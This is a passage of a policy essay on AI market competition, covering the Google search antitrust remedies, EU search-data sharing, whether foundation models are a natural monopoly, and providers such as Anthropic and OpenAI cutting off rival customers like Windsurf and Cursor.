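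The argument that competition improves search quality applies poorly to filters meant to stop people from using a model to write malicious software. Users can often tell when search results are poor, but they can't tell whether a filter catches 99% of malicious requests or 90%. Most of the people an attacker harms are not the provider's customers, so they can't switch to a competitor. Paying customers notice the filter mainly when it blocks legitimate work, such as a security engineer testing her own network, so a provider competing for their business has a reason to weaken it. More competition would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

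Market power could even help safety. A company that can worsen its product without losing revenue can probably also afford to add identity checks or refuse more requests. But that freedom doesn't make the company want to be cautious, and Google used its freedom partly to charge advertisers more.

Search engines and model providers also differ in their liability. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields search engines from most lawsuits over the pages they link to. A model provider has a weaker claim to that protection because it writes the answer itself. The threat of a lawsuit may also deter a large company more than a small one, which can go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. But plaintiffs have to trace the harm to a particular model before suing, and a large company can afford to fight them for years.

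Reputation's effect on safety is harder to judge. When ten firms share a market, customers can leave the one that has an accident and switch to the others. A single dominant provider would bear most of any loss of public trust in AI, so it would have more reason to avoid accidents. Yet Google's 2020 study suggests that people can put up with a lot from a product they use by default.

Model providers could test how users respond to safeguards by giving small groups stronger or weaker ones and counting how many leave, much as Google estimated the effect of worse search results. Google's study became public only through a court case. A regulator who wanted to know whether customers hold a provider to account over safety could ask for any such studies without waiting for a lawsuit.

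### Remedies written with chatbots in mind

At the 2023 trial, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the time Mehta issued his remedies decision on 2 September 2025, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to look things up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), he refused to make Google sell Chrome, or to require a sale of Android if other measures failed. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) attributes his restraint to the new competition from chatbots. The two US antitrust agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

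Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, Google's chatbot. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* explains that Google may still pay for non-exclusive placement because Mehta thought a complete ban on payments could hurt the companies receiving them, such as Apple. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes him as leaving open a ban "if competition is not substantially restored". Google must also give competitors some information about its search index (its catalogue of web pages) and certain user data, and supply them with search results and text adverts.

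The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025 and lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). In the accompanying *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Mehta explained that the judgment should cover chatbots because they answer many of the same questions as search engines, and because he wanted to stop Google from carrying its dominance in search over to generative AI.

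Before Mehta entered the judgment, the parties disagreed over what counts as a generative AI product. The government's definition covered anything that used the technology, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed narrow terms that might have excluded its future products. Mehta limited the definition to products with a principal function of answering questions on a wide range of topics from a broad range of public information.

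Mehta also decided who may receive Google's data. A company must meet security standards, accept regular privacy audits, pose no risk to US national security and show a plan to compete "in or with" the search markets. Because of the words "or with", a chatbot maker can qualify without running its own search engine. Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no trouble qualifying each year.

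Google had asked for the yearly check, warning that a company might qualify, drop its plans to compete and keep the data. The government called this red tape and preferred to audit companies that aroused suspicion. Mehta sided with Google because such audits would come only after the damage was done. Google benefits from requirements on its rivals, but its safety argument here was sound regardless of that interest, and Mehta could adopt it without letting Google run the check. He left enforcement to the government plaintiffs.

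Critics think the remedies were too lenient. *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* (Brennan, 2025) argues that Google is exceptionally well placed to use its search monopoly to dominate generative AI. The weakest point in the remedies is that Google can still pay for default placement. A rival that earns less per search will struggle to outbid it, whether or not the deal is exclusive. State governments are asking the appeals court to ban these payments, arguing that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

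Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling itself. It mainly argues that competing on the merits is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Meanwhile, they are still arguing in the trial court about what the judgment requires. Google complains that the government's demands go beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

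### Europe's order to share search data

The EU has also ordered Google to share search data, under a duty in the Digital Markets Act that has applied to it since March 2024. Google's first offer removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique searches and excluded AI chatbots. Rivals showed no real interest in it, according to the advertising news site PPC Land. On 16 July 2026, the day it also ordered Google to open Android to competing AI assistants, the Commission replaced that offer with binding terms. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that chatbots with search functions are eligible. (Whether ChatGPT itself counts as a search engine, with duties of its own, is a separate legal question.)

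From January 2027 Google must share what people searched for, which results they saw, where those results ranked and how people responded to them. A chatbot company may use the data to improve how it finds web pages to base its answers on, but not to train a general-purpose model. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have run a search engine there for two years or, if it is younger than that, raised more than €50 million. Google may charge its costs plus a limited return.

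Most of the remaining terms protect privacy. Google must withhold account details, search histories and exact times, and must make locations less precise. It also leaves out searches that are long or contain rare words. Recipients get the data at least seven days after the search, may not pass it on, and must undergo an independent audit within six months and every year after that.

Google objects that the EU's privacy rules for sharing search data aren't enough. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said that "Europeans' private searches would be exposed to unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymisation or users' consent. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters soon traced one number to a widow in Georgia because AOL had kept each person's searches together. The EU's rules forbid linking a person's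 searches in this way, but a single search can still expose someone if it includes a name and an illness.

Rare searches are the ones rivals most lack and the ones most likely to identify someone. Tech Policy Press' *US Court's Remedies Not Enough* quotes Mehta admitting that it would be challenging to anonymise such large datasets while keeping them useful. The Commission left out searches containing rare words, which protects users but also preserves part of Google's advantage. Google's first offer would have excluded far more, with no disadvantage to Google. Independent attempts to identify people from the shared data would be better evidence than either side's assurances. The Commission can reopen the decision if such tests show that the safeguards are failing.

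The remedy also gives more companies access to sensitive data, so more companies need oversight. In the United States, the government plaintiffs oversee which companies qualify. In Europe, Google may assess each applicant for serious security and data-protection risks before sharing data, which gives the gatekeeper some say over which rivals get access. PPC Land reports an analyst's view that Bing and DuckDuckGo are likely to benefit sooner than smaller European engines such as Ecosia and Qwant, which have yet to build the systems to use the data.

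### The fines, and how long everything took

A week later the European Commission fined Google €890 million (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Of this, €460 million was for self-preferencing, because Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results better positions and richer displays than rivals' results. The other €430 million was for restricting steering in its app store, Google Play. Google limited how developers could direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and charged developers too much for too long when they did.

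Alphabet, Google's parent, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so the two fines together amount to roughly a day's revenue. The accompanying orders matter more. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties of up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and it had already begun testing changes to its search pages. Discussions continue over how the ban on self-preferencing applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI-written answers into Google Search. If Google answers a question itself at the top of the page, rivals may have no ranking to challenge.

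The table measures each matter from the start of the conduct or, for the Digital Markets Act, from the date Google's duties took effect.

| Matter | Conduct or duty began | Case opened | Order or fine | Time from start to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US search defaults | 2005 (revenue share with Apple) | October 2020 | December 2025 | About 20 years |
| EU self-preferencing | March 2024 | March 2024 | July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
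| EU steering on Google Play | March 2024 | March 2024 | July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| EU search data | March 2024 | January 2026 | July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |

The European figures make the system look better than it is. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, in conduct that went back to 2008. Google's appeals lasted until 2024. Another case, about Android and conduct from 2011, ended only on 2 July 2026, when the EU's highest court confirmed a fine of €4.125 billion.

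Delay usually helps the dominant firm, and Google went on collecting searches that its rivals never saw. In the American case, the delay also improved the remedy in one respect. An order written in 2021 would probably have covered only search engines, and Google could have repeated the same contracts with its chatbot. But the rise of chatbots was also Mehta's reason for going easier on Google, so he relied on competition from an industry that Google was itself entering.

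The search-data case moved fastest once it began, taking less than six months. The Commission only had to specify what an existing duty required, not prove that Google had broken the law, but in exchange it gave up the power to impose a fine in that proceeding. To change a dominant AI company's conduct within months, a government would need such a duty already in force and officials ready to use it. Google's duty to share search data had applied for 22 months before the Commission opened the case.

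## How concentrated the market for foundation models is

No foundation model provider has held a lead like Google's in search, where it handled about 90% of American queries in 2020 after leading for many years. The provider that earns the most from business customers has changed since 2023. Some economists still expect one or two companies to dominate the market because of the cost of developing a model.

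### The natural monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is an example, because a second set of pipes under the same street adds cost without delivering more water. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models also tends toward natural monopoly. A provider pays to train a model once, before serving any customers, and each request then costs little to answer, so the average cost per request falls as the provider handles more of them.

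Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to run, where tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose also that customers want 4 billion batches of a million tokens. The table gives the average cost per batch when equal-sized providers, each with its own model, share the market.

| Development cost per provider | Batches customers want | One provider | Two providers | Four providers |
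|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4 billion | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| $2 billion | 40 billion | $1.05 | $1.10 | $1.20 |
| $20 billion | 40 billion | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.00 |

In the first row, one provider does the whole job for $6 billion, while two providers together spend $8 billion. If customers regard the two models as interchangeable, each provider gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $1, and neither recovers its $2 billion. Eventually one gives up and the other can raise its price. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought the market was already near this kind of price war, with the leading laboratories barely covering their running costs. Some weaker firms gave up that year. Microsoft paid $650 million to license the technology of the start-up Inflection AI and hired its founders and most of its staff. Amazon and Google made similar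 deals with Adept and Character.ai.

A company also gains economies of scope when it serves many industries with one model. If a hospital group, a law firm and a travel company each trained a $2 billion model, they would spend $6 billion in total. Training one shared model and adapting it for each of them at $50 million apiece would cost $2.15 billion.

The second and third rows of the table show why the argument doesn't settle the matter. If demand grows tenfold and development costs stay the same, a second provider adds very little to the average cost. If both grow tenfold, it adds as much as before. Korinek and Vipra said it was unclear which would grow faster. Spending on computing power for the leading models had been tripling every year, a rate that would multiply it about thirtyfold in three years. Business spending on AI has since grown about a hundredfold in three years, to an annual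 rate of $176.8 billion in September 2026, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). But the same venture capital firm estimates that companies now spend $102.5 billion a year developing models, or 58 cents for every dollar businesses spend using AI.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, agree that development cost matters only relative to the size of the market, and conclude that it is small by that measure. They compare a guess of $1 billion for training OpenAI's GPT-5 with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue. That ratio looks too favourable beside Menlo's estimate, but the two aren't quite comparable, because Menlo's covers several competing developers and their research on future models, while Goldstein and Salib's covers one finished model.

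Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that followers can train comparable models for much less. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million in 2024, though that figure leaves out the research before the final training run. V3 was well ahead of GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib argue by analogy that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, the first railway could not have charged monopoly fares for long.

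Followers can therefore hold down the price of capabilities that last year's best model had. They have much less effect on the price of capabilities that only this year's best model has, and businesses spend most of their money on those. Open-weight models, which include most of the cheap followers, handled 19 per cent of the tokens that American businesses used in September 2026 but received 4 per cent of the spending. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek predicted roughly this pattern, with strong competition behind the frontier and little at it.

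### RAND's test and the question of data

In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 study for RAND, an American research organisation, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk tested whether the market is a natural monopoly. They drew up criteria and compared them with how companies make foundation models. The criteria included whether sellers offer much the same product, whether average cost falls with scale and with the range of uses, whether a firm that leaves the market loses its initial investment, and whether the product becomes more valuable as more people use it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports RAND's view that the market "exhibits relevant characteristics of a natural monopoly", which is weaker than calling it one.

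The first criterion has become harder to meet. In September 2024 the leading models were close to interchangeable. Korinek and Vipra calculated that users comparing answers side by side would prefer OpenAI's top model to Google's only about 52 per cent of the time. By July 2026 Anthropic was earning more from its models than any competitor while charging more per token, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Customers who pay extra for one model presumably don't regard it as interchangeable with the others. Several providers can survive in such a market even if one could supply everyone more cheaply, but each has some power over the customers who need what its model does best.

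Network effects in this market are weak. A ChatGPT user gains little when a neighbour joins, and a provider's main benefit from having more users is more training data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that newcomers can instead license data, collect it from the web or generate it artificially, and that a small, well-chosen dataset often works better than a large one. The paper notes that by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib add that developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. For that, a company needs well-designed tasks more than millions of users.

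User data gives less of an advantage in foundation models than in search, where Google's record of clicks on rare phrases gave it results that Bing could not match. Google has more data about its users than any other model provider, from YouTube, Gmail and search, yet it lost ground in sales to businesses in 2026, so data alone doesn't decide who wins. The Mercatus paper, however, defines a barrier to entry narrowly, as a cost that leaves consumers worse off than a government remedy would. A start-up that has to raise billions of dollars before it can compete would still face a barrier in the ordinary sense.

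### Who has how much of the market

In earlier reports, Menlo estimated that OpenAI received about half of business spending on model access in 2023. By the end of 2025, Menlo estimated Anthropic's share at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), in China's National Business Daily, gives the 2026 estimates as 55 per cent for Anthropic, 31 for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The three companies also received 69 per cent of all business spending on AI, including applications, up from 50 per cent a year earlier.

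The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The three firms' shares alone add up to about 2,770 for 2025 and 4,070 for 2026. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, based its figures on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. TechRadar's account of July revenue supports the finding that Anthropic leads in sales, but OpenAI led in an August survey of which platform businesses mainly used to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that of the 162 businesses that named a platform, 33 per cent chose OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and 11 per cent Anthropic.

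| Measure | Date | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on generative AI (Korinek and Vipra) | End of 2023 | OpenAI, 39% | Microsoft, 30% | Google, 7% |
| Use of chatbots (*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*) | January 2025 | ChatGPT, 59.5% | Microsoft Copilot, 14.3% | Google Gemini, 13.5% |
| Main platform for building agents (Marshall) | August 2026 | OpenAI, 33% | Google, 24% | Anthropic, 11% |
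| Business spending on model access (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | OpenAI, 31% | Google, 9% |

In 2023 Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so the first two companies in the top row were really selling one firm's technology.

The two 2026 surveys can both be right. A spending share gives a bank with a $50 million bill a thousand times the weight of a start-up with a $50,000 bill, while a survey of main platforms counts each firm once. If a few heavy users account for much of Anthropic's lead, it could shrink quickly when they cut back. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites an index of purchases by more than 85,000 American businesses, in which spending by the heaviest AI users peaked in July.

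### Signs that rivals can still get in

The best evidence that the market is open is that its leader has changed. OpenAI overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious winner in 2017 because it had the money and the computers and had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses. Elon Musk's xAI had a model ranked third in the world 17 months after it was founded, although few founders can pay what Musk paid.

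Prices have also fallen fast. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in the 18 months after GPT-4 came out. In 2025 it charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and then $1.25 for GPT-5, which was more capable. Customers' bills have not fallen at the same rate, because agents use far more tokens than people typing questions do. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, agents now account for 80 per cent of tokens.

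Many businesses also use more than one provider. In Marshall's survey, 75 businesses had OpenAI's agent tools, and 52 of them made those tools their main platform. Forty-five used Anthropic's, but only 17 of them made those their main platform. A business that already has a second provider's tools installed can move work to that provider much faster than one starting from nothing.

Suppose a tool maker spends $1 million a month on one model and would need $600,000 to rewrite and retest its product for another. If the provider has a better model than its competitors for six months, it can raise the price by 10 per cent until they catch up. The increase costs the tool maker $600,000, so switching would save nothing. If the lead lasts only three months, the provider can raise the price by 20 per cent. In both cases the provider can extract about as much as it would cost the tool maker to switch,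 so anything that lowers that cost, such as a standard API, reduces the provider's power.

### Signs that the leaders are settling in

Goldstein and Salib describe training a near-frontier model as cheap, but reaching the frontier is expensive. In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank invested in a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI, and Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month. A newcomer with a much better method would still have to raise a comparable sum, and the companies best able to supply it already own parts of the leading developers.

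Microsoft had put $11 billion into OpenAI by 2024 and was its only cloud supplier. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was also building its own models, could use this position to stifle OpenAI. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, worried that Microsoft might instead come to dominate cloud computing and reserve the best of it for OpenAI. Three companies held 65 per cent of the cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia alone designed the chips that the most advanced models needed.

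Neither has happened so far. OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their exclusive arrangement in April 2026, according to KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*. Barnett's *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy* (2026) defends the cloud companies' stakes as an efficient division of labour, and Anthropic and OpenAI probably could not have grown so quickly without them.

Investments in rival providers make market shares harder to interpret. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns a stake in Anthropic, so Google gains something when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a price war between them would hurt it, even though it gains when either one succeeds. Small stakes without control may have little effect, but a regulator who counts Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as three independent competitors should check how independent they are.

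The leaders' own use of AI could matter more than any of this. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the laboratory with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. If a follower needs 12 months for each generation of model and the leader, with better internal tools, needs 10, a two-month lead grows to eight months after three more generations. The gap may close instead if the follower can save time by copying the leader's methods. The loop also weakens if each improvement is harder to find than the last. OpenAI's loss of first place among business customers suggests the effect was not decisive up to 2025. But models have since become much better at programming, and a laboratory can keep its strongest model for its own researchers, so the earlier record may be a poor guide.

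### Serial monopoly

Economists use the term "serial monopoly" for a market that always has a dominant firm, but a different one every few years. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, describes the model market similarly, saying that most of the money goes to the strongest models and that nobody's lead is permanent.

The leader has real power in the meantime. Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts with businesses that use up the tokens they have bought, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. OpenAI responded by being more flexible, but this limits the leader's power only to the extent that customers think the second-best model is good enough.

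Critics of antitrust action tend to question whether AI companies' market power will last. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* says that durable market power remains "elusive", and Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing for now, partly because the prospect of temporary profits encourages companies to invent, as it does under patent law. This is a fair argument against regulating prices, but it is weaker on access, because a start-up that loses the best model for six months could run out of money before it gets access back.

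Past changes of leader don't prove that the lead will keep changing. Facebook displaced MySpace and then led its part of the market for many years. Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms often went through years of fierce, loss-making competition before a shake-out left one or two. The three years of changing leaders in AI are consistent with either continued turnover or a similar shake-out. Rising switching costs, or a leader that raised its prices without losing customers, would be warning signs of a shake-out.

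### Market share and gatekeeping

Neither market shares nor the number of competitors can establish that a provider is a gatekeeper, because neither shows how hard it is for customers to switch. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) presents a mathematical model of when a provider profits by giving rival applications worse service. The model assumes a single dominant supplier. The paper notes that there were three major suppliers in April 2026 and leaves that case for later work.

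If one of three suppliers treats a customer badly, the customer is protected as long as the other two want its business. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) observe that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all make or invest in applications, so all three may want an independent coding tool to fail. Each also has a reason to keep selling to it, since refusing would send the revenue to the other two. Market shares don't show which motive is stronger.

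ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together accounted for about 91 per cent of use among the public in 2026, up from about 85 per cent in 2025, according to Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*. Having three firms protects outside businesses less in this market, because if most people stick to one assistant, each firm controls access to its own users, making it a "competitive bottleneck".

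Three companies receive 95 per cent of what businesses spend on model access, which is convenient for a government that wants to supervise AI. But usage is less concentrated than spending. Open-weight models handle 19 per cent of tokens, so close to a fifth of what American businesses do with AI may happen on models whose makers can't monitor it.

The effect on the companies' own caution is less encouraging. Vipra and Korinek, among others, think a dominant provider might take more care, but that assumes it doesn't have to hurry. A firm whose lead may last only a year has much of a monopolist's power over its customers but is still under competitive pressure to release its next model quickly.

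## Model providers cutting off their own customers

A model provider can stop supplying a customer that competes with it, and market shares can't show whether it will. Anthropic did this three times between June 2025 and January 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the coding tool Cursor, but dropped the plan before it took effect.

### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf sold a coding tool whose default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 its sales were running at $100 million a year, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. In early May the press reported a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose access to Claude models within five days. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes frustrated users leaving for competing tools.

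An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Both explanations could be true, since a provider short of computing power has to turn someone away. But neither mentioned Claude Code, the coding tool that Anthropic had launched in February and was selling to the same programmers.

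OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect Windsurf's product. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and other leaders. Cognition, which makes another coding agent, bought the rest of the company. By November Windsurf's users could choose from more than 20 models, including Claude.

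### OpenAI and xAI lose Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI still launched GPT-5 that month.

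In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor while developing its own model. Cursor was Anthropic's customer and xAI was Cursor's, but Anthropic could block xAI without cutting off Cursor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that the company is "not perfectly good" at keeping other AI companies from using its models internally.

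Cursor was already worried because it depended on Anthropic's models while programmers were quickly taking up Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code. On 5 January, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff at an emergency meeting that the company had to build its own model, according to The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings*. In March, *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026) described Cursor as a $30 billion start-up that competition from Anthropic and OpenAI could bring to a halt.

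Cursor and xAI both became part of SpaceX, which Musk also runs. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February and agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. By then SpaceX and Cursor had been training a model together for months (Fortune, 2026), and they released Grok 4.5 in July. The purchase closed on 14 August.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor, and its reversal

Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor also allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership, so it would have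 lost that option by waiting to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but said Cursor would not get its forthcoming model, Astra.

Others saw a commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes model access becoming a way to compete, with the withdrawal strengthening Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. In a statement reproduced by the software vendor Beam AI, Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". OpenAI had supplied Cursor, competed with it and invested in it, through a start-up fund that led an $8 million investment in Cursor's parent company in 2023.

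Musk said he "couldn't care less". *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (Shah and Kalia) reported that within hours Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier decisions. It had refused to supply a coding tool that OpenAI might buy, and in January it had blocked xAI, which Cursor's owner had absorbed by the time Anthropic expanded supply. The reason for the difference may be commercial, because Anthropic had since formed a partnership with SpaceX.

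OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting Cursor off. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also credited technical progress by the two teams. So OpenAI could address its concern without cutting off access, although SpaceX might not have accepted the new terms without the threat.

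### How much power a provider has over Cursor

Truell estimated that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic. If half of the developers using those models had left when Cursor lost them, its use would have fallen by roughly 2.5 per cent. But even those developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices.

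Anthropic could have done far more damage by cutting off Cursor. Brookings describes Cursor as built largely on Anthropic's models, but Cursor has not published Claude's share of its traffic. Suppose it was 60 per cent in early 2026. If the users behind half of that traffic had left, Cursor would have lost 30 per cent of its use, and most of the remaining Claude users would have had to change models at once. With the five days' notice that Windsurf got, Cursor could not have rewritten and retested its prompts for another model in time. That threat helps explain why Truell wanted his own model and why selling to a company that trained models looked attractive.

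Whether a provider profits from cutting off a customer depends on where that customer's users go. Suppose 1,000 of Cursor's users rely on one provider's model. The provider makes $10 a month in profit on each of them through Cursor, and would make $25 a month on each one who moved to its own coding tool.

| Users who follow the model to the provider's tool | Monthly profit before the cut-off | Monthly profit after | Change |
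|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $10,000 | $2,500 | −$7,500 |
| 40 per cent | $10,000 | $10,000 | None |
| 70 per cent | $10,000 | $17,500 | +$7,500 |

With these numbers, the provider profits only if more than 40 per cent of the users follow it. Few will if another model in Cursor is nearly as good, which is why Anthropic's extra computing power mattered in August, but many more will if the provider's model is well ahead. A provider may also accept a loss to weaken a rival or to keep its model's answers out of a competitor's training data.

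*OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that OpenAI has little leverage over Cursor, because Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan. Cursor had protected itself by using models from several providers and building its own, which a start-up with a few months' cash can't do. Staying independent was harder, as Windsurf now belongs to another coding company and Cursor to a model provider.

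A provider can also quietly give a rival slower or older service instead of cutting it off, and the rival may never find out why its product got worse. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a model provider it had partnered with.

### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's commercial terms, as Brookings quoted them in March 2026, bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models. Google's terms bar developers from using its services to "develop models that compete with the Services". OpenAI still barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

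Anthropic's clause is by far the broadest because it covers competing products as well as competing models. Read literally, it would let Anthropic cut off any coding tool, since Anthropic sells one. Its reach would also grow each time Anthropic entered a new business. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell software and information to those professions, fell sharply. A start-up that had spent a year building a contract-checking service on Claude could then have been in breach without changing anything.

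Brookings concludes that every major provider has an explicit policy of disconnecting developers of competing applications. The Google and OpenAI clauses it quotes are narrower, since a legal app that trains no model would break neither. Those two companies may have other grounds for closing an account, such as OpenAI's right to cancel after Cursor's sale.

Anthropic doesn't enforce its clause strictly, because it supplied Cursor throughout. But when nearly every successful customer breaks a rule, the provider can choose whom to punish, so each customer has a reason not to annoy it.

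### Why antitrust law rarely helps

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. In the leading case, *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), telecommunications law required Verizon to let competing phone companies use its local telephone network in New York. A law firm that bought its phone service from one of those competitors alleged that Verizon had filled the competitors' orders badly to drive their customers away. The Supreme Court held that even if this was true, it did not break antitrust law.

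The court gave three main reasons against forcing a company to share what it built. Both the company and its rivals would have less reason to invest. Judges would have to set the price, quantity and quality of what the company supplied, which they do poorly. And making competitors negotiate with one another may help them collude.

An earlier case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), left a narrow exception. The owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the full public price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict for the rival because the larger company had given up profitable sales for no apparent reason except to hurt a competitor. In *Trinko*, the court placed that case at or near the limit of what the law forbids.

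Windsurf's case is closer to *Aspen Skiing* than Cursor's, because Anthropic abruptly ended an existing and presumably profitable relationship. Windsurf would still have struggled in court. A plaintiff first has to show monopoly power, which courts rarely find when a company has less than half the market, and Anthropic had about 40 per cent of business spending on model access at the end of 2025. Anthropic could also have argued that it gave up no profit, because if it had more demand than computing power, it could have sold Windsurf's share to someone else at the same price. OpenAI would have had a stronger defence against Cursor, since its market share was smaller and its contract expressly allowed it to cancel.

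A provider would be in a weaker legal position if it offered a coding tool its best model only on condition that the tool drop all competing models. Courts treat exclusive arrangements more strictly than a simple refusal to deal, and one ruled against Google over its default-search contracts.

The EU's rules on switching cloud services leave a similar gap. Constantin points out in an August article that they protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not customers whose provider cuts them off.

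### The Vanderbilt neutrality proposal

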